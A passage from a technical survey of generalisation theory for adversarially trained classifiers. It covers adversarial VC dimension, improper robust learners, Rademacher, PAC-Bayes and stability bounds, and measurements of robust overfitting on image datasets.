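They tested the method on ten standard data sets for binary classification. In each of ten runs per data set, they used 15% of the data for training, 40% for testing and the remaining 45% to fit a generator, which produced the synthetic auxiliary sample. Under Euclidean attacks of size 0.05, the intersection method always had the lowest test error. The single outer ball came next, followed by adversarial training on a mixture of real and auxiliary data, adversarial training alone and ordinary logistic regression. The results were similar for attacks of size 0.2 and without an attack.

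The single outer ball and plain adversarial training used the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the second ball. Cross-validation chose the radii from a list that included zero, which suggests that a positive radius helps when the sample is small. Because the radii came from cross-validation, the containment theorem doesn't apply to the fitted models.

### Allowing every classifier

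Kim and Kwon place no restriction on the model. Ordinary training then has no useful guarantee, because a classifier can memorise the sample and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The transport cost in their version of the problem prevents this. For the cost $(\|x'-x\|/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, the previous section showed that the adversary's gain $\phi$ is Lipschitz in the input for every classifier, with a constant $L_c$ of at most $p/\epsilon$. The class of all classifiers therefore gives a class of Lipschitz gain functions.

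Let $\hat f$ minimise the average gain on the sample and $f^*$ minimise it under $P$, and write $\phi_{\hat f}$ and $\phi_{f^*}$ for the corresponding gains. Since $\hat f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample,

$$\mathbb E_P[\phi_{\hat f}]-\mathbb E_P[\phi_{f^*}]\;\le\;2\max(2,L_c)\,W_1(P,P_n),$$

where the distance counts a difference in labels as 1. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension and $n^{-1/d}$ for $d\ge3$, with an additional logarithm at $d=2$. For bounded data, an intrinsic dimension can replace $d$.

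The factor multiplying $W_1(P,P_n)$ matters as much as the rate. For $p=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is 40, so the bound falls below 1 only when $W_1(P,P_n)$ is under 0.025. Ignoring constants in the rate, this requires 64,000 samples in three dimensions and about $10^{16}$ in ten. The bound is compatible with Li and Li's classifier whenever new inputs typically lie more than $\epsilon/p$ from the nearest training point, as they do in high dimension.

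Kim and Kwon's theorem excludes the zero-or-infinite cost of a pointwise attack, for which the optimal risk can jump after an arbitrarily small shift of the data. One can still reach the pointwise attack by comparing two budgets (derived here). Their adversary never moves an input further than $\epsilon$, and moves up to $(1-\eta)\epsilon$ cost at most $(1-\eta)^p$. For losses between 0 and 1, therefore,

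$$R\big(\hat f_{(1-\eta)\epsilon}\big)\;\le\;\min_fR(f_\epsilon)+2\max\Big(2,\frac p\epsilon\Big)W_1(P,P_n)+(1-\eta)^p.$$

The trained classifier withstands a slightly weaker attack almost as well as the best classifier withstands the full one. Using two attack budgets avoids the jump that occurs when classes are exactly $2\epsilon$ apart. With $\eta=0.1$ and $p=50$, the last term is 0.005, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ the middle term multiplies the distance by 1,000. In three dimensions, bringing that term down to 1 would take about a billion samples.

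The same paper shows that the slow rate comes from bias rather than chance variation. Let $V_n$ be the optimal worst-case value on the sample. If the dual problem has a unique solution, $\sqrt n\,(V_n-\mathbb E[V_n])$ has a normal limit in any dimension. For two classes with densities on connected regions, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness except in a degenerate case where the adversary matches all the mass of one class with the other. The spread of $V_n$ is thus of order $n^{-1/2}$, and any error that shrinks more slowly is bias. This bias makes the training risk too low on average, by the optimizer's curse. With suitable random noise added to the inputs, the optimal value also fluctuates around its population counterpart at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, but the guarantee then applies to the noisy data.

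Kim and Kwon leave extending their theory to neural networks for future work. But the Lipschitz bound on $\phi$ holds for every classifier, so their deviation bound covers networks of any size with a loss between 0 and 1 (derived here). A rate better than $n^{-1/d}$ would have to come from the structure of the network.

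## Guarantees proved directly for adversarial training

The previous section's bounds on the robust gap either grow with the number of parameters or shrink like $n^{-1/d}$. Other researchers worked without transport distances. They measured the complexity of the class of pointwise robust losses in different ways, or studied how much a single training example affects the algorithm's output.

### Counting patterns of errors

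A class of classifiers with outputs $+1$ and $-1$ shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every labelling of those points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Linear classifiers on $\mathbb R^d$ have VC dimension $d+1$. In the plane, they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. Without attacks, a finite number of samples suffices for learning under every data distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

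Under attack, the relevant patterns are those of success and failure. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define the adversarial VC dimension $a$ as the largest number of labelled points on which attacks can succeed and fail in every combination as the classifier varies. Suppose a learner minimises the empirical robust error exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its population robust error is then within $\alpha$ of the best in the class if the number of samples is at least

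$$C\,\frac{a\log(a/\alpha)+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant.

For linear classifiers and any attack within a norm ball, $a$ is still $d+1$, because the attack only raises the signed distance from the decision boundary that a labelled point must exceed, from 0 to $\epsilon$. When the weights $w$ are scaled to dual norm 1, this distance is $y(w^\top x-b)$, which is linear in $w$ and the offset $b$. Distances that depend linearly on $d+1$ unknowns can't fall above and below a common threshold in every combination for more than $d+1$ points.

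For other classes, the VC dimension can be larger under attack. Cullina and colleagues study classifiers on the integer grid in $d$ dimensions that output $+1$ at a single special point and $-1$ elsewhere. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points $+1$. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1. In two dimensions, suppose also that the points $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have the true label $-1$, and that the special point is a corner of the unit square $\{0,1\}^2$. The attack on $(-1,1)$ succeeds when the first coordinate of the special point is 0, and the attack on $(1,-1)$ succeeds when the second coordinate is 0. The four corners therefore produce all four patterns of success and failure. The same construction in $d$ dimensions shatters $d$ points.

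An attack can also make learning easier. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers matter. If one of them is always right, a single example is enough to identify it, even when the class contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) notes that a finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robust learning.

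### A class on which adversarial training fails

A large adversarial VC dimension weakens the bound, but it doesn't prove that learning fails. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails. A proper learner must output a member of the class, as adversarial training does.

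The construction uses $3m$ points so far apart that their attack balls don't overlap. For each choice of $m$ of these points, the class contains one classifier, which outputs $-1$ at one location inside the ball of each chosen point and $+1$ everywhere else. An attack therefore succeeds on the $m$ chosen points and fails on the other $2m$. No two classifiers output $-1$ at the same location, so a classifier that outputs $-1$ at two locations is the only one to output $-1$ at either of them. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1.

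Let the data be uniform on $2m$ of the points, all with the label $+1$. The learner doesn't know which $2m$ points these are. One classifier in the class withstands every attack on this distribution. After $m$ samples, at least $2m$ points remain unseen, and each of them is in the support of the distribution with probability at least one half. The learner has to choose a classifier that is vulnerable at $m$ points. Even if all $m$ are unseen, on average at least half of them are in the support, so the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12m/2m=1/4$. With probability at least 1/7 the error exceeds 1/8. Combining such classes for every $m$ gives a single class, still of VC dimension at most 1, that no proper learner can learn from any number of samples.

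The classifier that always outputs $+1$ would have no robust error on these distributions, but it isn't in the class. The class is artificial, and its classifiers make isolated errors at hand-picked locations. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any class of neural networks behaves the same way.

### Learning with a vote

A finite VC dimension $v$ is enough for robust learning under every possible attack if the learner may output a classifier outside the class. Montasser and colleagues prove this with a majority vote. They first assume that some classifier in the class has no robust error. For every subset of about $v$ training examples, the learner picks a classifier from the class that is right on every attacked version of those examples. For any weighting of the attacked inputs, at least one of these classifiers is wrong on less than a third of the total weight. The learner then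 uses boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, to produce a list of classifiers. For each attacked training input, at least five ninths of the classifiers in this list are right.

Among about $v^*$ classifiers drawn at random from the list, a majority is still correct at every such input. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. It is always below $2^{v+1}$, and according to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), it does grow exponentially in $v$ for some classes. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is only proportional to $v$.

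The final vote depends on only $k$ of the $n$ training examples, where $k$ is of order $v\,v^*$. For a fixed choice of these examples, the remaining $n-k$ are a fresh test set. Allowing for all $n^k$ choices shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a vote without robust training errors has a population robust error of at most

$$\frac{k\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $k=500$, the bound is 11%. The argument does not depend on the form of the loss, so it holds with or without an attack. The required sample size is of order $v\,v^*/\alpha$, up to logarithms, and of order $v\,v^*/\alpha^2$ if no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The method is far too slow for practical use because it repeats robust training about $n^v$ times.

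Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, reduced the dependence on the VC dimension from exponential to linear for tolerant learning, an easier goal in which the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier does under a slightly stronger attack. Their learner is "almost proper", meaning that its output resembles a member of the class.

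The exponential dependence has now disappeared without tolerance too. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove sample sizes of order

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

for the cases with and without a perfectly robust classifier. These match the lower bounds for learning without any attack. For $v=10$, the earlier factor $v\,v^*$ could be as large as about 20,000, and it is now 10.

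This settles the worst case over all distributions and attacks, but it doesn't explain why adversarially trained networks generalise poorly. The previous construction shows that the optimal learner must sometimes return a predictor outside the class, whereas adversarial training always returns a single network from the class. The VC dimension of a network class is typically at least of the order of the number of weights, so with ten million weights and 50,000 images, the sample is much too small for either formula to give a useful guarantee.

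### A distribution that needs more data under attack

Robust learning can still require many more samples than ordinary learning for a particular distribution. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and co-authors that, for data from two spherical Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, a constant number of samples is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs at least of order $\sqrt d/\log d$.

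A calculation shows where these two sample sizes come from. Suppose the classes are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, each coordinate of $\theta$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and every coordinate of every input has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma=d^{1/4}$. A learner averages the vectors $y_ix_i$ and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With $d=3{,}072$ and a single sample, each weight is mostly noise, but the weak signals in all the coordinates add up, and the classifier misclassifies only about 16% of new inputs. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 exploits all the noisy weights at once and raises the error to about 98%. The learner needs 11 samples before the average margin under attack is positive.

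A better learner can't avoid the problem entirely. Let $m$ be the mean of $\theta$ given the $n$ samples. A new input with label $y$ is then normally distributed around $y\,m$, with the same spread for both labels. If no coordinate of $m$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker can shift the input by $-y\,m$. Its distribution is then the same for both labels, so no classifier does better than a coin flip. The coordinates of $m$ have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/\sigma$, and the largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as large. The attacker therefore wins as long as $n$ is below roughly

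$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{2\log d}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.5$ this is less than one sample at $d=3{,}072$ and nine samples at $d=1{,}000{,}000$. The ratio of robust to ordinary sample size grows without limit, but the numbers are tiny compared with any image dataset. The increase also depends on the distribution. Cullina and colleagues report that Schmidt and co-authors found the increase only for linear classifiers in a second model, which has binary coordinates.

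These results are consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem. Linear classifiers have VC dimension $d+1$, so in the worst case ordinary and robust learning both need a number of samples proportional to $d$. Under the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs far fewer samples than in the worst case.

### Rademacher complexity under attack

For linear classifiers, one can compute the effect of an attack on Rademacher complexity almost exactly. An attacker who changes each input coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett consider all weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$. The largest value of $\|w\|_1$ in this class is $W d^{1/q}$, with $1/p+1/q=1$. Let $\mathfrak R$ and $\mathfrak R_\epsilon$ be the Rademacher complexities of the margins without and with the attack. Then

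$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R,\ \frac{0.35\,\epsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_\epsilon\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\frac{0.5\,\epsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The upper bound holds because the reduction $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the same for every sample, so it is multiplied only by the sum of the random signs, which is of order $\sqrt n$. The proof of the lower bound pairs each set of signs with its opposite and uses the fact that $w$ and $-w$ are both in the class.

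The dimension enters through the factor $d^{1/q}$, which equals 1 for $p=1$, when the class bounds $\|w\|_1$ directly, and $\sqrt d$ for $p=2$. Yin and colleagues conclude that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless $\|w\|_1$ is bounded.

For images, though, this extra term is small compared with the ordinary complexity. For the earlier images with 3,072 independent pixels, of typical length 32, the usual bound on the ordinary complexity is $32/\sqrt n$ at $p=2$ and $W=1$. An attack of $8/255$ per pixel, a standard choice, adds at most $0.87/\sqrt n$, or less than 3%. The ordinary bound already depends on the dimension through the length of the image.

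For neural networks, there is no simple formula for the attacked loss. Yin and colleagues, and Khim and Loh, therefore bounded a surrogate loss, according to Montasser and colleagues. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, also lists Rademacher analyses by Awasthi and colleagues (2020) for networks with one hidden layer and by Xiao and colleagues (2022), who use covering numbers to analyse deep networks.

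The sup-norm covering argument from the previous section shows what form a deep-network bound takes. Suppose that inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$, that the attacker can move them by at most $\epsilon$, and that layer $j$ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $s_j$. With activations such as rectified linear units and no biases, changing one layer's weight matrix by a matrix of norm $t$ changes the output at any attacked input by at most $(B+\epsilon)\,t$ times the product of the other layers' factors. For $k$ weights this leads to a complexity of order

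$$(B+\epsilon)\,\Big(\prod_j s_j\Big)\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

up to logarithms. The attack appears only in $B+\epsilon$. For images of length 32 and a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it raises the bound by less than 2%. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 2 contribute a factor of 1,024, and $\sqrt{k/n}$ contributes another 14 in the standard example. Like the covering bound in the previous section, the formula is uninformative with or without an attack.

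### Bounds for networks with random weights

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid covering the whole class by considering a network whose weights are random. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior distribution $\pi$ over the weights. After training, one chooses any other distribution $q$, for instance a Gaussian centred at the trained weights, and draws new weights from it for every prediction. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $q$ at once,

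$$\mathbb E_{f\sim q}[R(f_\epsilon)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{f\sim q}[R_n(f_\epsilon)]+\sqrt{\frac{H(q\,\|\,\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $H$ is the relative entropy. Weights drawn from the prior can't depend on the sample, so their training and population risks are close. Switching from $\pi$ to $q$ raises the average of any quantity $X$ to at most $H(q\|\pi)+\log\mathbb E_\pi[e^X]$. Taking $X$ as $2n$ times the squared gap gives the bound. The theorem holds for any bounded loss, including the pointwise robust one. It also covers an attacker who sees the drawn weights before choosing the attack, because the maximum over attacks is inside the average over $q$.

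The number of weights matters only through the relative entropy. With 50,000 images and $\delta=5\%$, the last term is 10 percentage points if the relative entropy is about 990. If both distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ in every weight, the relative entropy is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. With ten million weights, keeping it at 990 requires $s$ to be about 71 times the root-mean-square change that training makes to a weight. The network must withstand attacks despite this noise, so a useful bound generally requires either training with the noise or choosing a prior that is already close to the solution.

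In a survey table, Than and Phan (2025, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*) credit Mustafa and colleagues (2024) with PAC-Bayes bounds that are non-vacuous, meaning below the trivial value, but only for stochastic networks. They also list training or fine-tuning and a compressible model among the requirements. The bounds apply to the randomised network rather than to the single trained one. Computing them also requires an upper bound on the robust training loss, but a PGD attack gives a lower bound.

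Than and Phan claim a bound for unmodified trained networks. For one large image model with a validation error of 20%, they compute an upper bound of 30%. The theorem concerns ordinary error, but it requires only a bounded loss and independent samples, so it would apply directly to the pointwise robust loss too. As stated, however, the theorem can't be right. If the data distribution is continuous, a model can be right on the $n$ training points and wrong everywhere else. Its true error is then 100%, but the stated bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for every model without training errors. The proof outline replaces the trained model with a fixed one, which removes the dependence on the sample that causes overfitting.

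### Stability of the training algorithm

A stability argument bounds the generalisation gap of the model that training produces, rather than of every model in the class. If replacing one training example and retraining moves the weights by at most $\eta$ on average, and the loss changes by at most $L_w$ per unit change in the weights, then the loss on the replaced example changes by at most $L_w\eta$ on average. The expected generalisation gap is therefore also at most $L_w\eta$.

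For ordinary training with a smooth convex loss, the two runs stay close. When both use the same example, a sufficiently small gradient step doesn't increase the distance between their weights. Only the replaced example pushes them apart, and it comes up in about one step out of $n$.

Under attack, the loss is no longer smooth in the weights, because a small change in the weights can make the worst input jump. In one-dimensional regression with the loss $(wx-y)^2$, the attacker moves $x$ upwards or downwards depending on the signs of $w$ and of the residual, and the attacked loss is $(|wx-y|+\epsilon|w|)^2$. Its slope jumps by $4\epsilon|y|$ as $w$ passes through zero. In general, let $L_{ww}$ and $L_{wx}$ be the Lipschitz constants of the loss gradient $\nabla_w\ell$ with respect to the weights and the input. Since two worst inputs for the same example are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the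 gradients of the attacked loss at weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ differ by at most

$$L_{ww}\|w_1-w_2\|+2L_{wx}\epsilon.$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this notion of approximate smoothness to Xiao and colleagues (2022).

Each step on a shared example can now increase the distance between the runs by up to $2\mu L_{wx}\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the step size. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, add up these increases for convex losses. They study several machines that each hold part of the data and exchange weights with their neighbours. With $n$ examples in total and $T$ steps, the expected robust gap is at most

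$$2L_w\,\mu T\Big(L_{wx}\,\epsilon+\frac{L_w}{n}\Big).$$

For a single machine, this bound agrees with the earlier result of Xiao and colleagues. The term with $\epsilon$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, and it is 1,500 times the other term if both constants are 1, $\epsilon=0.03$ and $n=50{,}000$. With a step size of 0.01, the bound then reaches 10 points after about 170 steps, compared with 250,000 steps without an attack.

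Hosseini and colleagues combine the bound with a convergence rate for the optimiser. They find that longer training lowers the optimisation error but raises the bound on the gap, so they recommend stopping early. With all constants set to 1 and a small step size, the best stopping time gives an excess robust risk of about $2\sqrt{\epsilon+1/n}$. This is 0.35 in the example and 0.009 without an attack.

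For linear models, the constant term is an artefact of the proof. If training starts from zero, the weights have length at most $\mu TL_w$ after $T$ steps, so the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers applies and shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for any fixed $T$ and $\epsilon$. Hosseini and colleagues tested their bound with logistic regression on 200-dimensional synthetic data. The measured gap grew with $\epsilon$ and $T$, as predicted, but every run used ten machines with ten examples each, so the experiment did not test how the gap depends on $n$.

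A cruder argument that doesn't use smoothness can give a better bound. For a convex loss, a step on a shared example increases the squared distance between the runs by at most $4\mu^2L_w^2$, so after $T$ steps these increases add up to a distance of at most $2\mu L_w\sqrt T$. In the example, this is smaller than the term with $\epsilon$ after about 1,100 steps, but like that term, it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

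Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which even a smooth gradient step can drive two runs apart. Zhang and colleagues give a bound for cross-entropy training under attack with a step size that falls like $1/t$. Let $L_\theta$ be the Lipschitz constant of the network's output in the weights, and let $\beta_\theta$ and $\beta$ be the Lipschitz constants of its gradient in the weights and in the input. For large $n$ the bound tends to

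$$\frac{2L_\theta\,(4\beta\epsilon+2L_\theta)}{2\beta_\theta+L_\theta^2}\,T.$$

Part of this remains even at $\epsilon=0$, so the formula doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. If $\beta_\theta=L_\theta^2$, the formula's value exceeds 1 after a single step. For it to stay below 0.1 for 100,000 steps, $\beta_\theta$ would have to be about two million times $L_\theta^2$. The assumption of a smooth gradient also excludes rectified linear units.

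*Does Order Matter* cites two other extensions from 2024, both stability analyses of narrower settings. One covers shallow networks with smooth activations, and the other covers "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by updating the attack and the weights together.

### The law of robustness

A separate line of work studies how large a model's Lipschitz constant must be if the model fits noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of robustness for a broad family of data distributions. A model that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs at least of order $nd$ parameters, about $d$ times as many as it needs to fit the examples alone. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, $nd$ is about 154 million. Wu and colleagues proved a version for all bounded distributions that doesn't involve the number of parameters. It shows that the Lipschitz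 constant must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. This bound is weak in high dimension, since $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004 for the same images.

*Does Order Matter* connects these results to the robust gap for the squared loss. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the label given the input, which no model can predict. If a model $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack changes its output by at most $L\epsilon$. Its robust training risk is therefore at most $(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+L\epsilon)^2$, while its population robust risk is at least $s^2$. Hence

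$$R(f_\epsilon)-R_n(f_\epsilon)\;\ge\;s^2-\big(\sqrt{R_n(f)}+L\epsilon\big)^2.$$

With $s^2=0.25$, a training risk of 0.04 and $L\epsilon=0.1$, the robust gap is at least 0.16, while the ordinary gap of the same model is at least 0.21. The inequality shows that overfitting to noise persists under attack, but it doesn't explain why the gap should be larger with an attack than without one.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the gap for the class of all $L$-Lipschitz models with outputs between $-1$ and 1. Under attack, the squared loss is the larger of two ordinary squared losses, one for the highest output the attack can produce and one for the lowest. Both outputs are $L$-Lipschitz functions of the input, so the attack at most doubles the Rademacher complexity. For $d\ge3$ and data of diameter $D$, the complexity is at most of order $(1+LD)\,n^{-1/d}+n^{-1/2}$, regardless of the number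 of weights. Comparing the two bounds on the gap recovers Wu and colleagues' order $n^{1/d}$ for the Lipschitz constant of a model that fits noise.

*Does Order Matter* then restricts the class to losses with a small mean square and obtains a lower bound on $L$ that depends on $\epsilon$. For a fixed attack and growing $n$, this bound levels off at order $1/\epsilon$, and the authors conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes at this local scale. The change comes from the proof, because the conditions on the model still hold with $\epsilon=0$ (the ordinary loss never exceeds the attacked one), and the same inequality then gives the larger order $n^{1/d}$ for the same models. The restriction also helps little in high dimension, since it reduces only the term of order $n^{-1/2}$.

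### Assumptions and tightness compared

In the table, $v$ and $a$ are the ordinary and adversarial VC dimensions, and the rates omit logarithms and constants. The last column assumes ten million weights and 50,000 images.

| Result | Model it covers | Main assumptions | Size of the bound | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullina and colleagues | Exact minimiser of the robust 0–1 error | Finite $a$ | $\sqrt{a/n}$ | $a$ unknown |
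| Montasser and colleagues | A majority vote | Finite $v$ | $v\,v^*/n$ or $\sqrt{v\,v^*/n}$ | Uninformative |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | Output of a learner that may leave the class | Finite $v$ | $v/n$ or $\sqrt{v/n}$ | Uninformative |
| Yin and colleagues | Every linear classifier in the class | Bounded weights | $\mathfrak R+\epsilon Wd^{1/q}/\sqrt n$ | Does not apply |
| Covering bound for deep networks | Every network in the class | Bounded layers and inputs | $(B+\epsilon)\prod_js_j\sqrt{k/n}$ | Uninformative |
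| PAC-Bayes | A network with random weights | Prior chosen before the data | $\sqrt{H/n}$ | 10 points if $H\approx990$ |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Weights after $T$ gradient steps | Convex loss, Lipschitz gradients | $\mu T(\epsilon+1/n)$ | Does not apply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights after $T$ gradient steps | Lipschitz network and gradients | Constant times $T$ | Uninformative |
| *Does Order Matter* | Every $L$-Lipschitz model | Squared loss, bounded data | $(1+LD)\,n^{-1/d}$ | Uninformative |

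For a single trained network, a held-out test set gives a more precise estimate of the robust error than any of these bounds. With 10,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality determines that error to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, provided one can compute the worst attack on each image exactly. PGD again gives only a lower bound.

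## The measured gap in adversarially trained networks and its proposed explanations

The bounds in the previous section give little information about large trained networks, so researchers have had to measure the robust gap. They unexpectedly found that during adversarial training, robust test error first falls and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues made the first systematic measurements, on four image datasets: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They used residual networks, a standard architecture for images. On the three smaller datasets, the attacker used ten steps of PGD and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and cut the step size tenfold after epochs 100 and 150.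 For ImageNet, they continued training published networks with a pixel limit of 4/255.

The table compares the epoch with the lowest robust test error to the end of training. Clean error means test error without an attack.

| Dataset | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
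| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error is lowest shortly after the first cut in the step size, then rises by 8 points over the remaining epochs. Clean error falls slightly over the same period, so ordinary accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. On ImageNet both errors rise, although they fluctuate by roughly 9 and 14 points between the last few epochs.

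The gap is much larger than the rise in test error because falling training error also widens it. In the network that Yin and colleagues cite, the gap was 49 points.

Rice and colleagues then tried to prevent the overfitting. Gentler step-size schedules smoothed the curves, but the robust test error still rose, and the best epoch was worse than before. The most effective simple remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the network as it was at the best epoch. With 1,000 training images held out to choose that epoch, a smaller network reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when the epoch was chosen using the test set. Penalties on the weights, blanking out part of each image, and training on mixtures of two images all left final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Combining these remedies with early stopping gave errors between 46.3% and 48.6%, so they added almost nothing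 to early stopping alone.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress reported for newer training methods. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust errors, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and number of attack steps. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

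Of the additions tried, only more data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier lowered the robust error to 40.2% at the best epoch, but the error fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1% at the end of training.

### Too little data

A sample large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for robust accuracy, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section. The experiment with extra images supports this explanation, and later researchers greatly extended that experiment by generating images artificially.

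Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test loss, which mixes clean and attacked performance, with the formula

$$\frac{A}{k^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $k$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of images. The terms $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which they measured with a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Since $E$ depends on quality, an unlimited supply of poor images still leaves a higher loss than an unlimited supply of good ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise concludes from this work that low-quality data limit the benefit of scale.

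Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10. Its robust error is therefore about 26%, compared with a clean error of about 6%. The attack was AutoAttack, a combination of four methods that usually finds slightly more errors than PGD. In April 2026 this network still held first place on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. A modified version seemed to reach 75.28%, until a stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.10%.

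The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer applied. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited data, reaching this human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

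In the runs behind the formula, almost every image appeared only once. A network cannot memorise an image before seeing it, so its robust error on each new batch is an unbiased estimate of its robust error on fresh synthetic images. With this much data there is no robust gap, apart from the difference between synthetic and real images. The remaining errors must come mainly from other causes, such as limited network size, imperfect optimisation or attacked images that no longer match their labels.

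A shortage of data explains why a gap exists, but not why robust test error rises late in training. The CIFAR-10 networks with robust test errors of 43.2% and 51.4% were trained on the same 50,000 images.

### Wrong labels and hard examples

A second explanation concerns which examples the network fits last. If some labels are wrong, a network can reduce its training error on them only by learning something false. For the squared loss, the lower bound from *Does Order Matter*, given in the previous section, implies that a model has a robust gap if its training risk is below the noise level and attacks change its output only slightly.

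Noise in the original labels would normally harm clean accuracy too, but clean error on CIFAR-10 fell while robust error rose. Attacks can also create label noise. If training attacks sometimes alter an image so much that its label no longer fits, as in the human study, the network learns from wrong labels that appear only under attack. This explanation is also consistent with the finding that larger budgets cause more overfitting. However, Bartoldson and colleagues measured the 10% rate on attacks against their most robust network, and they cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. The rate may therefore be much lower for an ordinary network partway through training.

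Other researchers attribute overfitting to hard examples, whose loss stays high under attack until the network bends its decision boundary around them. In an experiment described below, Liu and colleagues gave more weight during training to the attacked examples with the highest loss, and overfitting decreased. This counts against the explanation, because one would expect the extra weight to increase overfitting if fitting hard examples were the main cause.

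### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that networks first learn features that several classes share and later discard them. In CIFAR-10, for example, wheels are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". They help rule out the other eight classes but also raise the score of the wrong vehicle.

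A small invented example shows why training might remove such a feature. Suppose a network gives an attacked training image of a car a score of 6 for "automobile", half of it from the wheels. The wheels also give "truck" a score of 3, and every other class scores 0, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.067. A second network gets the whole score of 6 from features specific to cars. It gives "truck" a score of 0, which lowers the loss to 0.022, so training favours it. Now suppose an attack on a new image removes all the evidence specific to cars. The first network still gives "automobile" a probability of 42%, while the second gives it 10%, the same as every other class.

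To test the idea, Wei and colleagues looked at the last layer, where each class score is a sum of contributions from individual features. For each class, they averaged these contributions over attacked test images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the averages of different classes. In a CIFAR-10 network, the similarity increased up to epoch 108, when robust accuracy was highest, and had clearly dropped by epoch 200. They report the same pattern for other datasets, architectures and attack norms.

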